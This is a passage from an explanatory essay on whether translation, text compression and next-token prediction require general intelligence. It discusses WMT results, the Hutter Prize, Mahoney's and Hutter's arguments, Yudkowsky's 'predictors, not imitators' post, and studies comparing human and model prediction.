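| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 (Algharb) |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 (GPT-4.1) |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

Different people scored different pairs, so scores are mainly comparable within a row. A winning translation can also be poor, as in Maasai, where Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the human translation by 9.8 to 9.6 out of 100. The human translations were ordinary agency work, without the extra editing that a contract or a published novel would get. But Bar-Hillel's standard was also an average qualified translator, and on these texts the best machines met it in most pairs.

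In 2026 the WMT organisers moved away from using independent human translation as the standard. Their plans encouraged translators to edit machine output when preparing the human versions, and left many language pairs without a human version (WMT, 2026). LLM Reference's *Best LLM for translation* (2026) gives some of the resulting human-evaluation ranks, averaged over language pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 4.8 and GPT-5.5 averaged 8.6, where lower is better.

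Bar-Hillel recommended that machines and human editors work together, and there is some evidence that this still gives the best results. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), by Ahrii Kim, Chanjun Park and Seong-heum Kim, describes an automatic judge that scored the 2026 entries. Human-edited machine translation had the best average rank, 1.3, while human translation from scratch averaged 13.3. The researchers caution that the judge may give higher scores to translations that stay close to the structure of the original.

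### Good averages and rare errors

A system can match professionals on average and still make errors that no professional would make. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,456 inputs, across 109 languages, that leading systems struggle with. One closely resembles Bar-Hillel's examples: "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all translated "nurses" into Czech with a form of *sestra*, which means a female nurse, while a human translator used a masculine word.

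To get this right, a translator has to infer that people who hold a men's record are men. The models surely have that information, and Zouhar and colleagues expect that a language model would catch the mistake if told to check the nurses' gender. The difficulty seems to be using the knowledge at the right moment without a prompt, which is the problem Bar-Hillel raised with the eight chairs. Extra computation may help. In *Hy-MT3*, the Tencent Hunyuan Team (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with and without written reasoning before the translation. The model's average score, as judged by an OpenAI model, was 82.7 with reasoning and 79.0 without.

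Bar-Hillel made two separate claims. He said that no program could ever translate certain simple sentences correctly, which the success on Winograd schemas makes very hard to believe. He also said that for any translation program, he could invent or find a sentence that it gets wrong. The *Last Translation Benchmark* shows that people can still invent or find such sentences for the leading systems of 2026. But its contributors looked for failures, and Zouhar and colleagues say that the results don't estimate the quality a typical user gets.

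People would also fail such a challenge if high quality meant freedom from error. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examined nine sets of WMT results from 2022 to 2024 in which annotators had marked the errors in the human translations. Depending on the language pair, between 19% and 87% of the human-translated segments had at least one error. For WMT25, a researcher re-examined nine translations of 40 documents from English into Serbian and found only 15 error-free passages in total. Seven were by Gemini 2.5 Pro, five by a system called Shy-hunyuan-MT and three by the human translators.

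Errors are still common in everyday machine translation. When the Hunyuan team had language models check 5,000 real-world translations by its previous system, the models found at least one accuracy problem in 56% of them. The new system reduced the share with mistranslations by 43%. The team notes that fluency checks rarely catch such errors, and Bar-Hillel had the same worry in 1960. A fluent translation that is right 95% of the time gives the reader few clues about where the errors are. Someone who can't risk even one serious error in a contract therefore still has a reason to pay an editor, even if the machine is better than the editor on average.

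Some of the systems that reached the professional average are fairly small. Algharb, which beat the human translators and every large general-purpose model in the English–Chinese evaluation, is an open model with 14 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) that its developers trained further for translation. Shy-hunyuan-MT has only 7 billion and shared first place for Korean and Italian, ahead of DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model with 671 billion. The small systems started out as general language models, so they had learned a good deal about the world, as Bar-Hillel argued a translator must. But few people would call a 7-billion-parameter model of 2025 generally intelligent. These results therefore count against the necessity claim for translation at an average professional's standard, at least between languages with plenty of text to learn from.

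## Is compressing text equivalent to intelligence?

The best translation systems of 2025 were built on language models, which first learn to predict text. In 1999, Matt Mahoney of the Florida Institute of Technology argued that perfect text prediction would be enough to pass the Turing test. He framed the argument in terms of compression because predicting text and compressing it are the same problem. Compression is also easy to measure by file size, and since 2006 programmers have competed for a prize based on the idea that better compressors must be smarter. The winning programs have passed a level that some people had described as a threshold for AI, but none can hold a conversation.

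### Prediction and compression

Lossless compression makes a file smaller while allowing the original to be reconstructed exactly. A good compressor gives short codes to likely text and long codes to unlikely text. The ideal code for text with probability *p* is −log₂ *p* bits long, which is also the formula for log loss. If a model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, they take 1, 2 and 3 bits, or 6 bits in total.

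A method called arithmetic coding turns such probabilities into an actual file by narrowing down an interval between 0 and 1:

1. Divide the interval among all the possible first words in proportion to their probabilities. The actual first word has probability 1/2, so it gets half the interval, say from 0 to 1/2.
2. Divide that half among the possible second words. The actual one gets a quarter of it, say the second quarter, from 1/8 to 1/4.
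3. Divide again for the third word, which gets an eighth of what is left, say the last eighth, from 15/64 to 16/64.

The final interval is 1/64 wide, since 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/64. In binary, 15/64 is 0.001111, and every number that begins with those six digits lies in the interval, so the compressor stores 001111. The decompressor runs the same model. Because 0.001111 lies in the lower half, the first word is the one assigned to that half. The decompressor then divides that half as the compressor did to find the second word, and so on. According to *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026), the file for a long text comes within a couple of bits of the ideal length.

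Any compressor also implies predictions. We can find them by compressing the text so far with each possible next word added. If one version is one bit shorter than another, the compressor is in effect treating its added word as twice as likely. Tommy He (2026) points out in *tufazip* that next-token prediction and compression therefore have the same objective once the tokens are fixed. Developers who train a base model to lower its log loss are training a compressor, even if they never compress anything with it.

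One objection is that people are intelligent but very bad at compressing text. Mahoney, in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* (2009), answers that compression has two parts. The first is judging which strings are likely, which people do well. For example, they know at once that "roses are red" is more likely than "roses are rod". The second is assigning codes, which requires the compressor and decompressor to use exactly the same probabilities. People can't do this, because no two people's estimates would match exactly and one person's estimates change from day to day. The second part is easy for computers, so almost all the difficulty of compression for them lies in the first.

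### Mahoney's argument

Suppose that a machine can compute P(*s*), the probability of a string *s* in human writing, for every possible string. A judge types a question *q*. The probability that a person would answer *a* is

P(*a*|*q*) = P(*qa*) / P(*q*),

where *qa* is the question followed by the answer. For example, if the question has probability 2⁻⁶⁰ and the question followed by "yes" has probability 2⁻⁶², a person would answer "yes" a quarter of the time. The machine picks its answer at random with these probabilities. Its answers then have the same distribution as a person's, and the judge has nothing to go on.

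This is a genuine reduction, and it takes little computation. The machine can build its answer one character at a time, so with an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, a 100-character answer takes about 2,700 evaluations of P. The program that requests these evaluations needs no intelligence, so the reduction satisfies Aaronson's rule that reductions must be weaker than the problems they connect. It has the same limitation as the proof for the Turing test, because the machine gives the answers people would give, including "no idea".

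Translation reduces to prediction in the same way, since a program can translate a sentence by predicting what follows "The French for 'The box was in the pen' is". Speech recognition also requires a model of how words sound. Mahoney's example is a recording that could be "recognize speech" or "reckon eyes peach", which sound nearly the same. To choose between them, a program combines the probability of the sound given the words with the probability of the words. A text predictor supplies only the second. Mahoney limits the claim to tasks that consist of reading and writing text, which excludes vision and robotics.

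The argument assumes that the judge and the human contestant share the same P, and that the judge notices any departure from it. Real people differ from each other and overlook things. Mahoney replies that both facts help the machine, because a judge who expects people to vary will excuse some odd answers, and a judge who misses an odd answer can't penalize it. That seems right as long as P is exact. If a machine says it comes from Lisbon, it must give the same answer an hour later. An exact P would ensure this, because the formula takes the whole conversation into account and people rarely change their answer about where they come from. An approximate P, estimated from the writing of millions of people, might not ensure it.

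A machine can pass the Turing test without being able to compress text optimally. In *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (1999), Mahoney argued that optimal compression is the harder task. Suppose people answer a question "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time, and a judge who knows this looks for typical answers. Under the judge's probabilities, "yes" takes 0.51 bits to encode and "no" takes 1.74, so a real person's answers average 0.88 bits. A machine that always answers "yes" averages only 0.51, so the judge would find its answers more typical than a real person's, though a judge who repeated the question to many copies of the machine would catch it. The same machine would be useless as a compressor, because it gives "no" a probability of zero and so has no code for it.

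Mahoney calls text compression "AI-hard" and defines the term as equivalence with every other text-based AI problem. The 1999 result supports only the usual, weaker sense of "at least as hard", and only for "ideal text compression, if it were possible". Nobody knows P, the true probability distribution of English text, so the distance between a given compressor and the ideal is unknown. Compression is also scored as an average, so a compressor close to the ideal could still answer unusual questions badly. Mahoney's argument therefore doesn't establish a file size at which a compressor should become intelligent.

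### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

Mahoney also makes the broader claim that compression is equivalent to general intelligence. He bases it on work that Marcus Hutter began publishing in 2000, which built on a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff invented in the 1960s. This method, called Solomonoff induction, predicts what comes next by combining the predictions of every program that could have produced the data so far. Each program has a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so one extra bit halves the weight.

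In *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, a page of questions and answers about the Hutter Prize, Hutter gives the example of a thousand digits that begin 14159 and end 01989. They look random, but they are the first thousand decimals of π. A short program can compute them, whereas a program that lists them must be much longer. Shorter programs get more weight in the prediction, so the programs that compute π dominate it, and the next digit is easy to predict.

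Suppose a 1,000-bit program generates the data, perhaps with some randomness. Solomonoff induction gives that program a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so the weighted vote assigns the actual data at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ times the probability that the true program assigns it. The vote's total log loss is therefore guaranteed to be at most 1,000 bits higher than the true program's, however much data arrives. Over a gigabyte of text, that difference is negligible.

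However, no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction. Even a string's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it, is incomputable. Mahoney gives the standard proof by contradiction. If a program could compute this length, a slightly longer program could go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity is at least 10,000 bits. But that longer program would be shorter than 10,000 bits, so the complexity of the string it printed would also be less than 10,000 bits.

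Hutter's AIXI adds actions to prediction. At each step an agent acts, then receives an observation and a numerical reward. AIXI uses Solomonoff's weights to predict the observations and rewards that each possible course of action would bring, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. It considers every program consistent with its experience and gives shorter ones more weight, so Mahoney simplifies when he describes Hutter's result as a proof that the best strategy is to guess that the shortest such program controls the environment. AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent does better on average across all computable environments when simpler ones have more weight. This is close to true by construction, since AIXI picks its actions to maximise that average.

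The AIXI result doesn't make compression equivalent to intelligence, because AIXI needs a reward and a planner as well as a predictor. Hutter names both compression and "utility maximization" as the key concepts for defining intelligence. A text compressor never acts or receives a reward, and its predictions don't change the text. The result also doesn't provide a machine that anyone could build. A bounded version considers only programs of up to *l* bits that run for at most *t* steps, and Mahoney gives its running time as proportional to *t* × 2ˡ. For programs of 100 bits, about the length of a twelve-letter word, 2ˡ is about 10³⁰.

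Shane Legg, then one of Hutter's doctoral students, proved in 2006 that predictors a computer can run must be complex to be powerful. For any such predictor, one can build a sequence of 0s and 1s by always choosing the digit it doesn't predict, so that it is wrong every time. A program can generate this sequence with only a copy of the predictor and an instruction to reverse its output, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n* bits must therefore be at least about *n* bits long.

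Legg's theorem rules out a short, practical program that learns everything. It is less relevant to text, because people who write encyclopedias aren't trying to defeat a particular predictor. The bound is also modest in practice, since a one-megabyte program is long enough to meet it for a complexity of 8 million bits.

### The Hutter Prize and Shannon's guessing game

Hutter launched the prize in 2006 for compressing the first 100 million bytes of a copy of English Wikipedia, and in 2020 extended it to the first billion. The rules require the program to run on a single processor core with less than 10 GB of memory. The size of the decompressor counts towards the score, because otherwise an entrant could hide the whole text inside it and submit an empty file.

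In July 2007, Baldrson's *Text Compressor 1% Away From AI Threshold*, a post on the technology site Slashdot, announced that the program paq8hp12 had reached 1.319 bits per character. The threshold was 1.3 bits, the upper end of the range Claude Shannon had estimated for human performance. The next winner passed it in May 2009, reaching about 1.28, but was no more intelligent than the program before it.

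Shannon asked people to guess a text one character at a time and recorded how many guesses they needed. His estimate was a range, 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character, because a record of guesses doesn't show how confident the guesser was. Suppose a person's first guess is right 80% of the time and the second is right otherwise. If the person is 80% sure of every character, each carries an average of 0.72 bits. The same record could come from someone who is certain of 60% of the characters and torn evenly between two options for the rest, in which case the average is only 0.4 bits.

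In 1978 Cover and King had people bet on the next character of a text, and estimated the entropy of English at 1.3 bits per character or less. Mahoney thinks this is too high, because people tend to overestimate the chances of rare events, and prefers an estimate of about 1 bit.

The 2024 prize record is well within Shannon's range. Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll compressed the billion bytes to 110,793,128, or about 0.89 bits per character, according to the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* page, which still listed this as the record in April 2026. Other programmers have built on their program, for example in the prize submission *cmix-obias*.

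Mahoney runs the *Large Text Compression Benchmark*, which uses the same file without the prize's hardware limits. Tommy He's tufazip took second place there in September 2026 by compressing the file to 105,388,353 bytes, or 0.84 bits per character. Downing (2026) reports in *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB with self-learning AI transformer* that tufazip needs two high-end Nvidia chips for about a week, and that by November a dozen programs that combine several methods could beat it.

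None of these figures is strictly comparable with Shannon's. His texts used only 27 characters and had no capitals or punctuation, which Mahoney estimates add about 0.25 bits per character. About a quarter of the Wikipedia file is tables, links and formatting codes, some of it very easy to predict and some of it, such as user IDs, very hard. Nobody has measured how well people would predict this file. Shannon's subjects had also used English all their lives, while the compressors mostly have to learn it from the file.

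That last difference matters a lot because a longer file gives a program more to learn from. The table shows the compressed size in bits per character, excluding the decompressor, for the first 100 million bytes and for the whole billion. The first three rows come from Mahoney's benchmark and the last from *ts_zip*, a compressor that uses a small language model.

| Program | First 100 million bytes | Full billion bytes |
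|---|---|---|
| paq8hp12any, a version of the 2007 winner | 1.30 | 1.06 |
| cmix v21 | 1.17 | 0.86 |
| nncp v3.2 | 1.19 | 0.85 |
| ts_zip | 1.11 | 1.08 |

The 2007 program compresses text to far below the supposed AI threshold if it is just given a longer file. The language model in ts_zip starts ahead because it had already learned English, but it doesn't keep learning from the file, so the other programs overtake it.

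The failure of the 1.3-bit threshold refutes the claim that general intelligence is necessary to reach it, but doesn't affect Mahoney's argument about ideal compression. In 2009 Mahoney proposed a better standard, that a program should compress the file as well as a person could predict it. Hutter suggests that people might get the file down to 75 MB, but this estimate applies Shannon's lowest figure, 0.6 bits per character, to a text that Shannon's subjects never saw.

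### What do the winning programs learn?

Hutter argues that the best compression requires understanding, and illustrates this with a passage about web documents from which twelve words are missing. A program that only matches patterns can fill some of the gaps from nearby phrases. But one gap is in the phrase "of which there are [...] types", which is followed by a list of two types. Filling it with "two" takes some grasp of counting.

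The example is fair, but filling each such gap saves very little space. If understanding raises the probability of "two" from 1/4 to nearly 1, it saves about 2 bits in a file that still takes 886 million. In *The Hutter Prize*, a lecture on the contest, Fraser (2026) similarly argues that a model of deep meaning takes up more space than it saves. Fraser adds that nobody knows whether the winning programs are learning grammar, meaning or just Wikipedia's formatting. The main changes that the *fx2-cmix* project page lists for the 2024 record include some language processing, which Fraser describes as simple, and a better order for the articles.

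Older evidence suggests that better compressors use more than spelling. In 1999 Mahoney took Thomas Hardy's *Far from the Madding Crowd* and swapped pairs of letters within words, pairs of words, or pairs of phrases. These swaps keep the file the same size but damage its spelling, grammar or flow of meaning. He then tested seven compressors on the damaged versions. The programs that did best on the original tended to lose the most from the damage, so they must have been using some of the structure that the swaps destroyed. But the best of them still needed 1.94 bits per character, and being sensitive to the order of phrases requires much less than following a plot.

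### Should a compressor pay for its own size?

Large language models predict text far better than the prize winners' components do, but they can't win because the prize adds a model's size to the size of the compressed text. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, an essay on the website of the pseudonymous writer Gwern, gives the example of a model that is one terabyte larger than its rival and saves 0.01 bits per byte of text. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so the model has to compress 800 terabytes of text before the savings make up for its extra size. It would save only 1.25 MB on the prize's billion bytes.

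Tacconelli (2026) shows how much the rule matters even for a small model. Tacconelli's program combines a language model of 135 million parameters with several simpler predictors, and compresses the first 100 million bytes to 11.7 million, compared with 14.6 million for cmix. The 11.7 million bytes don't include the model, which at two bytes per parameter would take up 270 million bytes, more than the text it compresses.

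Hutter has two reasons for the rule. A large model may have been trained on Wikipedia and stored parts of it, in which case its low loss would reflect memory. And a network's weights (its parameters) don't have to be stored if it learns them while compressing. The compressor predicts a stretch of text, encodes it and then trains on it. The decompressor recovers the same stretch, trains on it in the same way and ends up with the same weights. Most of tufazip works like this. Its file includes only a 4.33 MB starting point, from which the program grows a network of 163 million parameters. This answers the complaint about storing weights, but limits the network to what it can learn from one gigabyte of text plus that starting point.

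Gwern's essay proposes guarding against memorisation differently, by testing models on edits people make to Wikipedia after the models are finished. Entrants would receive the current champion's predictions and score only for improving on them. This test would suit Mahoney's argument better, because the argument requires accurate probabilities for new strings, regardless of how much space the machine takes up. Program length matters in Solomonoff's theory because it determines how much weight a hypothesis gets before any data arrives, but a model trained on much of the internet is no longer starting without data.

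### Compression and benchmark scores

In 2009 Mahoney called it an open question whether a program could learn a language model from unlabelled text alone. Large language models have since shown that one can, and researchers can now check whether models that compress text better are also more capable.

In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Delétang and colleagues set out the equivalence of prediction and compression and tested how far it extends beyond text. They used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained mostly on text, to compress images and audio. It reduced patches of photographs to 43% of their original size, compared with 59% for the standard format PNG, and recordings of speech to 16%, compared with 30% for FLAC. These figures don't count the size of Chinchilla itself, but they show that a model trained mostly to predict text can find regularities in quite different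 data.

Tommy He cites *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), by Huang and colleagues, which found that language models that compress new text better also get higher average scores on benchmarks. The relationship was close to a straight line in tests of about 30 public models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics.

This is good evidence that log loss correlates with ability among similar models. It doesn't extend to all compressors, since cmix beats ts_zip's language model on the billion bytes but can't answer questions. The correlation also doesn't show that better compression causes the higher scores, because developers who use more data and computation tend to improve both.

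Moreover, the study mainly concerned base models, and developers now achieve much of their improvement after pretraining. Post-training can raise a model's scores without improving its predictions of ordinary text. Extra computation when the model answers can do the same. For example, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash translated better when it reasoned in writing first, although its weights, and therefore its ability to compress a given text, were the same.

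## Is predicting human text harder than being human?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that learning to predict human text doesn't prevent language models from becoming more capable than the writers. He pointed out that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it, and concluded that the task GPTs (OpenAI's language models) train on is harder than being a human. He is right that prediction can be harder than writing, so the training objective doesn't limit models to human ability. But a model can also train on this objective and end up far below human ability.

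### Writing a text and predicting it

A writer can put down anything, but a predictor has to give a high probability to what this particular writer put down. Yudkowsky gives several examples in which predicting is harder:

- Scientists who write the results section of a paper copy down what they measured. A model that has read only the earlier sections has to work out how the experiment came out.
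- A reporter describes what happened that day, which perhaps nobody could have predicted.
- People make mistakes without trying, but to predict a mistake one has to know which mistakes this person tends to make. (Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress, an analogy that bears more on a model's motives than on the difficulty of its task.)
- An author may spend days on a page. A model has a fixed number of steps for each token, which Yudkowsky put at roughly 200 for GPT-4, so it has to predict almost at once what the author took days to find.

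Yudkowsky credits the general idea to Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, who said that learning to predict text is learning to predict the causal processes of which the text is a shadow. In a 2023 interview quoted in *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* in The New Atlantis, Sutskever said that predicting the next token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token".

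*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a 2026 post in the newsletter AGI Friday, develops an example it credits to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Doctors write case notes on patients with a new disease they don't understand. Recording that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later had a fever takes no insight. A weak model might predict the fever because "cough" and "fever" often occur together. To keep getting better at predicting many such notes, a model would eventually need something like a theory of the disease, which none of the doctors had.

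The news example may already be dated. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a mid-2026 blog post, reports that one founder's forecasting system turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. This is the founder's own account, and founders whose systems lost money have less reason to publicize their results.

Some text is hard to predict however intelligent the predictor is. Yudkowsky imagines a person making up words, "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo", and a mind that gives "mongo" a probability of 20%. That mind's loss on the word is 2.3 bits, compared with about 20 bits for a predictor that considers a million invented words equally likely. But if the earlier text gives no information about which of those words comes next, even an ideal predictor's loss is about 20 bits.

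### Multiplying and factoring

Yudkowsky's clearest example is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its two factors. Suppose each prime has 1,000 bits (about 300 digits). Whoever makes the list picks two primes and multiplies them, which takes a computer a tiny fraction of a second. A model that reads the page from left to right sees the product first and has to predict the primes. Cryptographers assume that nobody can factor products of this size quickly.

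Among numbers of 1,000 bits, about one in 690 is prime, so there are about 2⁹⁹⁹ / 690 ≈ 2⁹⁹⁰ such primes. A predictor that can't factor the product can do little better than treat them all as equally likely, and loses about 990 bits on the first prime. One that can factor it loses almost nothing, at most 1 bit if the list gives the two primes in random order. Neither loses anything on the second prime, because both can divide the product by the first.

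(The figure of 990 bits assumes a predictor that guesses all the way through. In the 1990s Don Coppersmith found a fast way to factor such a product for anyone who knows the first half of one prime's digits. A model that had learned this method would lose only about 500 bits, because it could calculate the second half of the prime.)

The difficulty depends on the order of the text. If the page gave the primes first, a model would have a loss of about 990 bits on each and could then get the product by multiplying. An ideal predictor has a total loss of about 1,980 bits in either order, but only a predictor that can factor comes close to this when the product comes first. In *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, Cao and Vempala (2025) make the general point that generating a document whole and generating it token by token are equivalent statistically, but not when computing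 time matters. They prove that if factoring is as hard as cryptographers assume, a fast program can generate documents of this kind with exactly the right probabilities, while any fast next-token model gets the distribution almost entirely wrong once the numbers are long enough. They prove this in a few lines by showing that anyone with a fast, accurate next-token model could factor a number by putting it in the prompt.

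NP-complete problems give similar examples. To write a document that shows a map and then a correct colouring, a writer can choose the colours first and draw borders only between countries with different colours. A model that reads the borders first has to find a colouring. Lin and colleagues proved a more general result in 2021. As *Beyond Autoregression* (2024) summarises it, some next-token probabilities take more than polynomial computation, and even approximating them is NP-hard. So for some texts, no model that is both compact and fast can compute the right probabilities.

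*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves a related theorem about filtering a language model's output to keep only the texts that obey a rule. If P and NP differ, then for some fast language models and some rules that a computer can check quickly, no fast next-token model can produce exactly the texts that remain. Checking a finished text is easy, but a next-token model has to determine at every step whether the text so far can still be completed in a way that obeys the rule.

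Prediction isn't always harder than writing, though. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) describes a condition under which a fast text generator also gives fast predictions. The generator must turn random numbers into texts so that larger numbers always produce texts later in alphabetical order. Say there are 1,024 numbers, and those from 600 to 663 produce the texts that begin with "th". That is 64 numbers, so "th" has a probability of 1/16. If the numbers from 610 to 657 produce the texts that begin with "the", the probability of "e" after "th" is 48/64, or 3/4. Repeatedly halving the search interval finds each end of a range in about ten tries for 1,024 numbers and about a thousand for 2¹⁰⁰⁰. A program that picks two primes and starts by printing their product doesn't meet this condition, because products that begin with the same digits come from pairs of primes scattered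 over the whole range.

### Harder by what standard?

Yudkowsky called it "naked mathematical truth" that the GPTs' training task is harder than being a human. Commenters on his post objected that a task's difficulty depends on the standard of performance. People's brains also predict what their eyes will see next, and doing that perfectly would be as hard as predicting the internet perfectly, since people also look at physics experiments and the results sections of papers. But brains only need to predict well enough for people to get by. Comparing perfect text prediction with an adequate human life therefore applies two different standards. If the standard for text is GPT-4's performance, neither task is clearly harder, because people can't predict text as well as GPT-4 and GPT-4 couldn't do everything a person does.

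Another objection is that people and models both have limited memory and computing time, and do best to use them where they improve predictions most. A training objective would reward a model for guessing "mongo" or factoring huge numbers, but the model won't necessarily learn to do either. Similarly, a person would profit from predicting lottery numbers, but this tells us very little about what people can do.

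In LessWrong's review of posts from 2023, a reviewer complained that the title of Yudkowsky's post makes a claim about what GPTs are, while the argument is only about the task they train on. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes a similar distinction. According to the theory of predictive coding, the brain also learns by predicting the next sensory data, but few people would say that a person is just a predictor of sensory data. Yudkowsky also inferred that GPTs probably don't think as humans do, because their task is different and harder. The reviewer replied that this inference depends only on the task being different, not on its being harder, which seems right.

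Yudkowsky answered that he had meant something more modest, that being human isn't enough to solve the GPTs' task. He was disputing the argument that a model trained on human text has no reason to learn anything that humans can't do. On this reading he is clearly right. Training rewards any reduction in loss until the model matches the ideal predictor. Human predictions fall far short of that ideal, so a model that predicts as well as people do can still reduce its loss substantially. As another commenter observed, the same is true of almost any task, including playing chess and computing the digits of π. Writers still cite the post, for example in *Implications Of Predicting The Next Token* (LessWrong, May 2026).

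### People against language models

A widely repeated estimate of how well people predict text came from ratings of how human some sentences sounded, which researchers extrapolated far beyond their data. It put people ahead of GPT-3, with a perplexity of 12 per word against 20.5. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the loss in bits, so these figures correspond to losses of 3.6 and 4.4 bits per word.

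In the first of two experiments in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people read passages from the web and guess the next token, showing them the correct one after each guess. The participants made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time on average. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same data, and GPT-Neo-125M, which has about a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, did better than every participant. Practice didn't seem to help much, since the seven people who made over 500 guesses scored between 26% and 32%.

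Some of the gap came from the way models divide text into tokens, which can be odd fragments of words. The gap shrank considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only whole-word tokens. An earlier study of a podcast transcript by Goldstein and colleagues found an even smaller gap, with 50 people's pooled guesses right 28% of the time and GPT-2's right 36% of the time.

The first experiment measured only people's best guesses, whereas log loss depends on probabilities. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so in the second experiment 54 people saw two candidates at a time, one from the original text and one from a small version of GPT-2. They rated how likely each was to be the original, choosing from eleven levels between 1% and 99%. Shlegeris and colleagues combined 1,640 of these ratings to estimate people's loss, and found it higher than that of GPT-2 small, which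 has 117 million parameters. This result is less certain than the first because some players found the scoring confusing and log loss penalizes overconfidence heavily. A person who gives the right token a 1% chance incurs a loss of 6.6 bits.

One critic objected that the comparison was unfair because the models had trained on exactly this task, while the people were playing an unfamiliar game. People's brains may also predict language better than people can report. Nagarajan and Bachmann (2024), in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, add that the models may have won partly because they store more general knowledge than any person. These are good reasons not to conclude that GPT-2 handles language better than the brain. But Shannon's subjects were also making deliberate guesses, and Mahoney's proposed standard for AI was human performance at predicting text. By the measure of these experiments,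 small models that wrote much less coherently than people had already met that standard. The necessity claim is therefore false for next-token prediction at the level people reach in such games.

Shlegeris and colleagues explain why being good at writing doesn't make someone good at predicting text. A writer needs only one reasonable continuation, but predicting well requires weighing all the plausible ones, including details that no reader would notice, such as how often a rare name occurs. People are good at writing coherently but had no reason to practise this kind of prediction.

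### Chess models that beat their teachers

A model can also play chess better than the people whose games it learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 50 million parameters on records of games from the chess website Lichess. One model was trained only on games between players rated no higher than 1,000, one with a limit of 1,300 and one with a limit of 1,500. The models learned to predict the text of the games character by character, and were not given a board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each then played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess engine, at three levels of strength. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

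The result depended on the temperature, which controls how a model picks from its probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each move with the probability it assigned to that move. Near 0, it almost always picks the most likely move. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated below 1,000 and below 1,300 both played at around 1,500. Under the usual formula for chess ratings, a player rated 1,450 scores about 93% against one rated 1,000. The model trained on players rated below 1,500 didn't exceed that rating.

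Zhang and colleagues explain the gain as a majority vote. Suppose that in some position 40% of the players find the best move and the others make a dozen different mistakes. At a temperature of 1, the model plays the best move 40% of the time. Near 0 it plays it every time, because no single mistake is as common. Zhang and colleagues prove that at a temperature of 1 a perfect imitator can't beat the best of its teachers, because its average result is just the average of theirs. (The proof assumes that each teacher is equally likely to have supplied the move in any position.)

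The measurements fit this explanation. Lowering the temperature raised the first model's estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 23% to 30%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because stronger players' moves vary less, which was true in the positions they could compare. They also found that lower temperatures helped language models answer questions about Wikipedia articles.

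A vote removes only the mistakes that people don't share. If 60% of the players make the same mistake in a position, a model at low temperature makes it every time. Zhang and colleagues therefore say that their result is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts. The result does show that a model trained on human behaviour can outperform those humans, but this model did so only because the researchers changed how it picked its moves. Lower log loss would have made its moves at a temperature of 1 more like those of the players it was trained on.

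### What does training guarantee?

*The Limit of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025) also argues that a text model can have an ability that its ordinary output doesn't show. Suppose a base model has somehow worked out how to make advanced AI safe, and someone prompts it with "The solution to alignment is:". The model will probably continue by saying that nobody has solved the problem, because that is what people write. Presenting the prompt as part of a textbook from 2050 doesn't help much, since on today's internet such a passage is most likely to be fiction or a discussion of prompts.

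The essay also argues that training on web text can't lead to superintelligence, because the web contains no superintelligent behaviour. That doesn't follow. The author of the list of primes only multiplied, but a model would have to factor to predict the list well. A better argument in the essay is that text may not contain enough information to identify what caused it. Many theories of human psychology might fit everything people have written, and a scientist would choose between them by doing experiments, which a model can't do during pretraining.

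Developers now have other ways to bring out a model's abilities and add to them. In *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors*, McGoldrick (2026) explains that pretraining makes a token more likely because it came next in an existing text, while reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards makes a token more likely because the model produced it in an answer that a checker scored highly. The LessWrong reviewer who objected to Yudkowsky's title also argued that the question of what a model could learn from human text alone was already academic in 2024, because developers were using synthetic data and other training methods.

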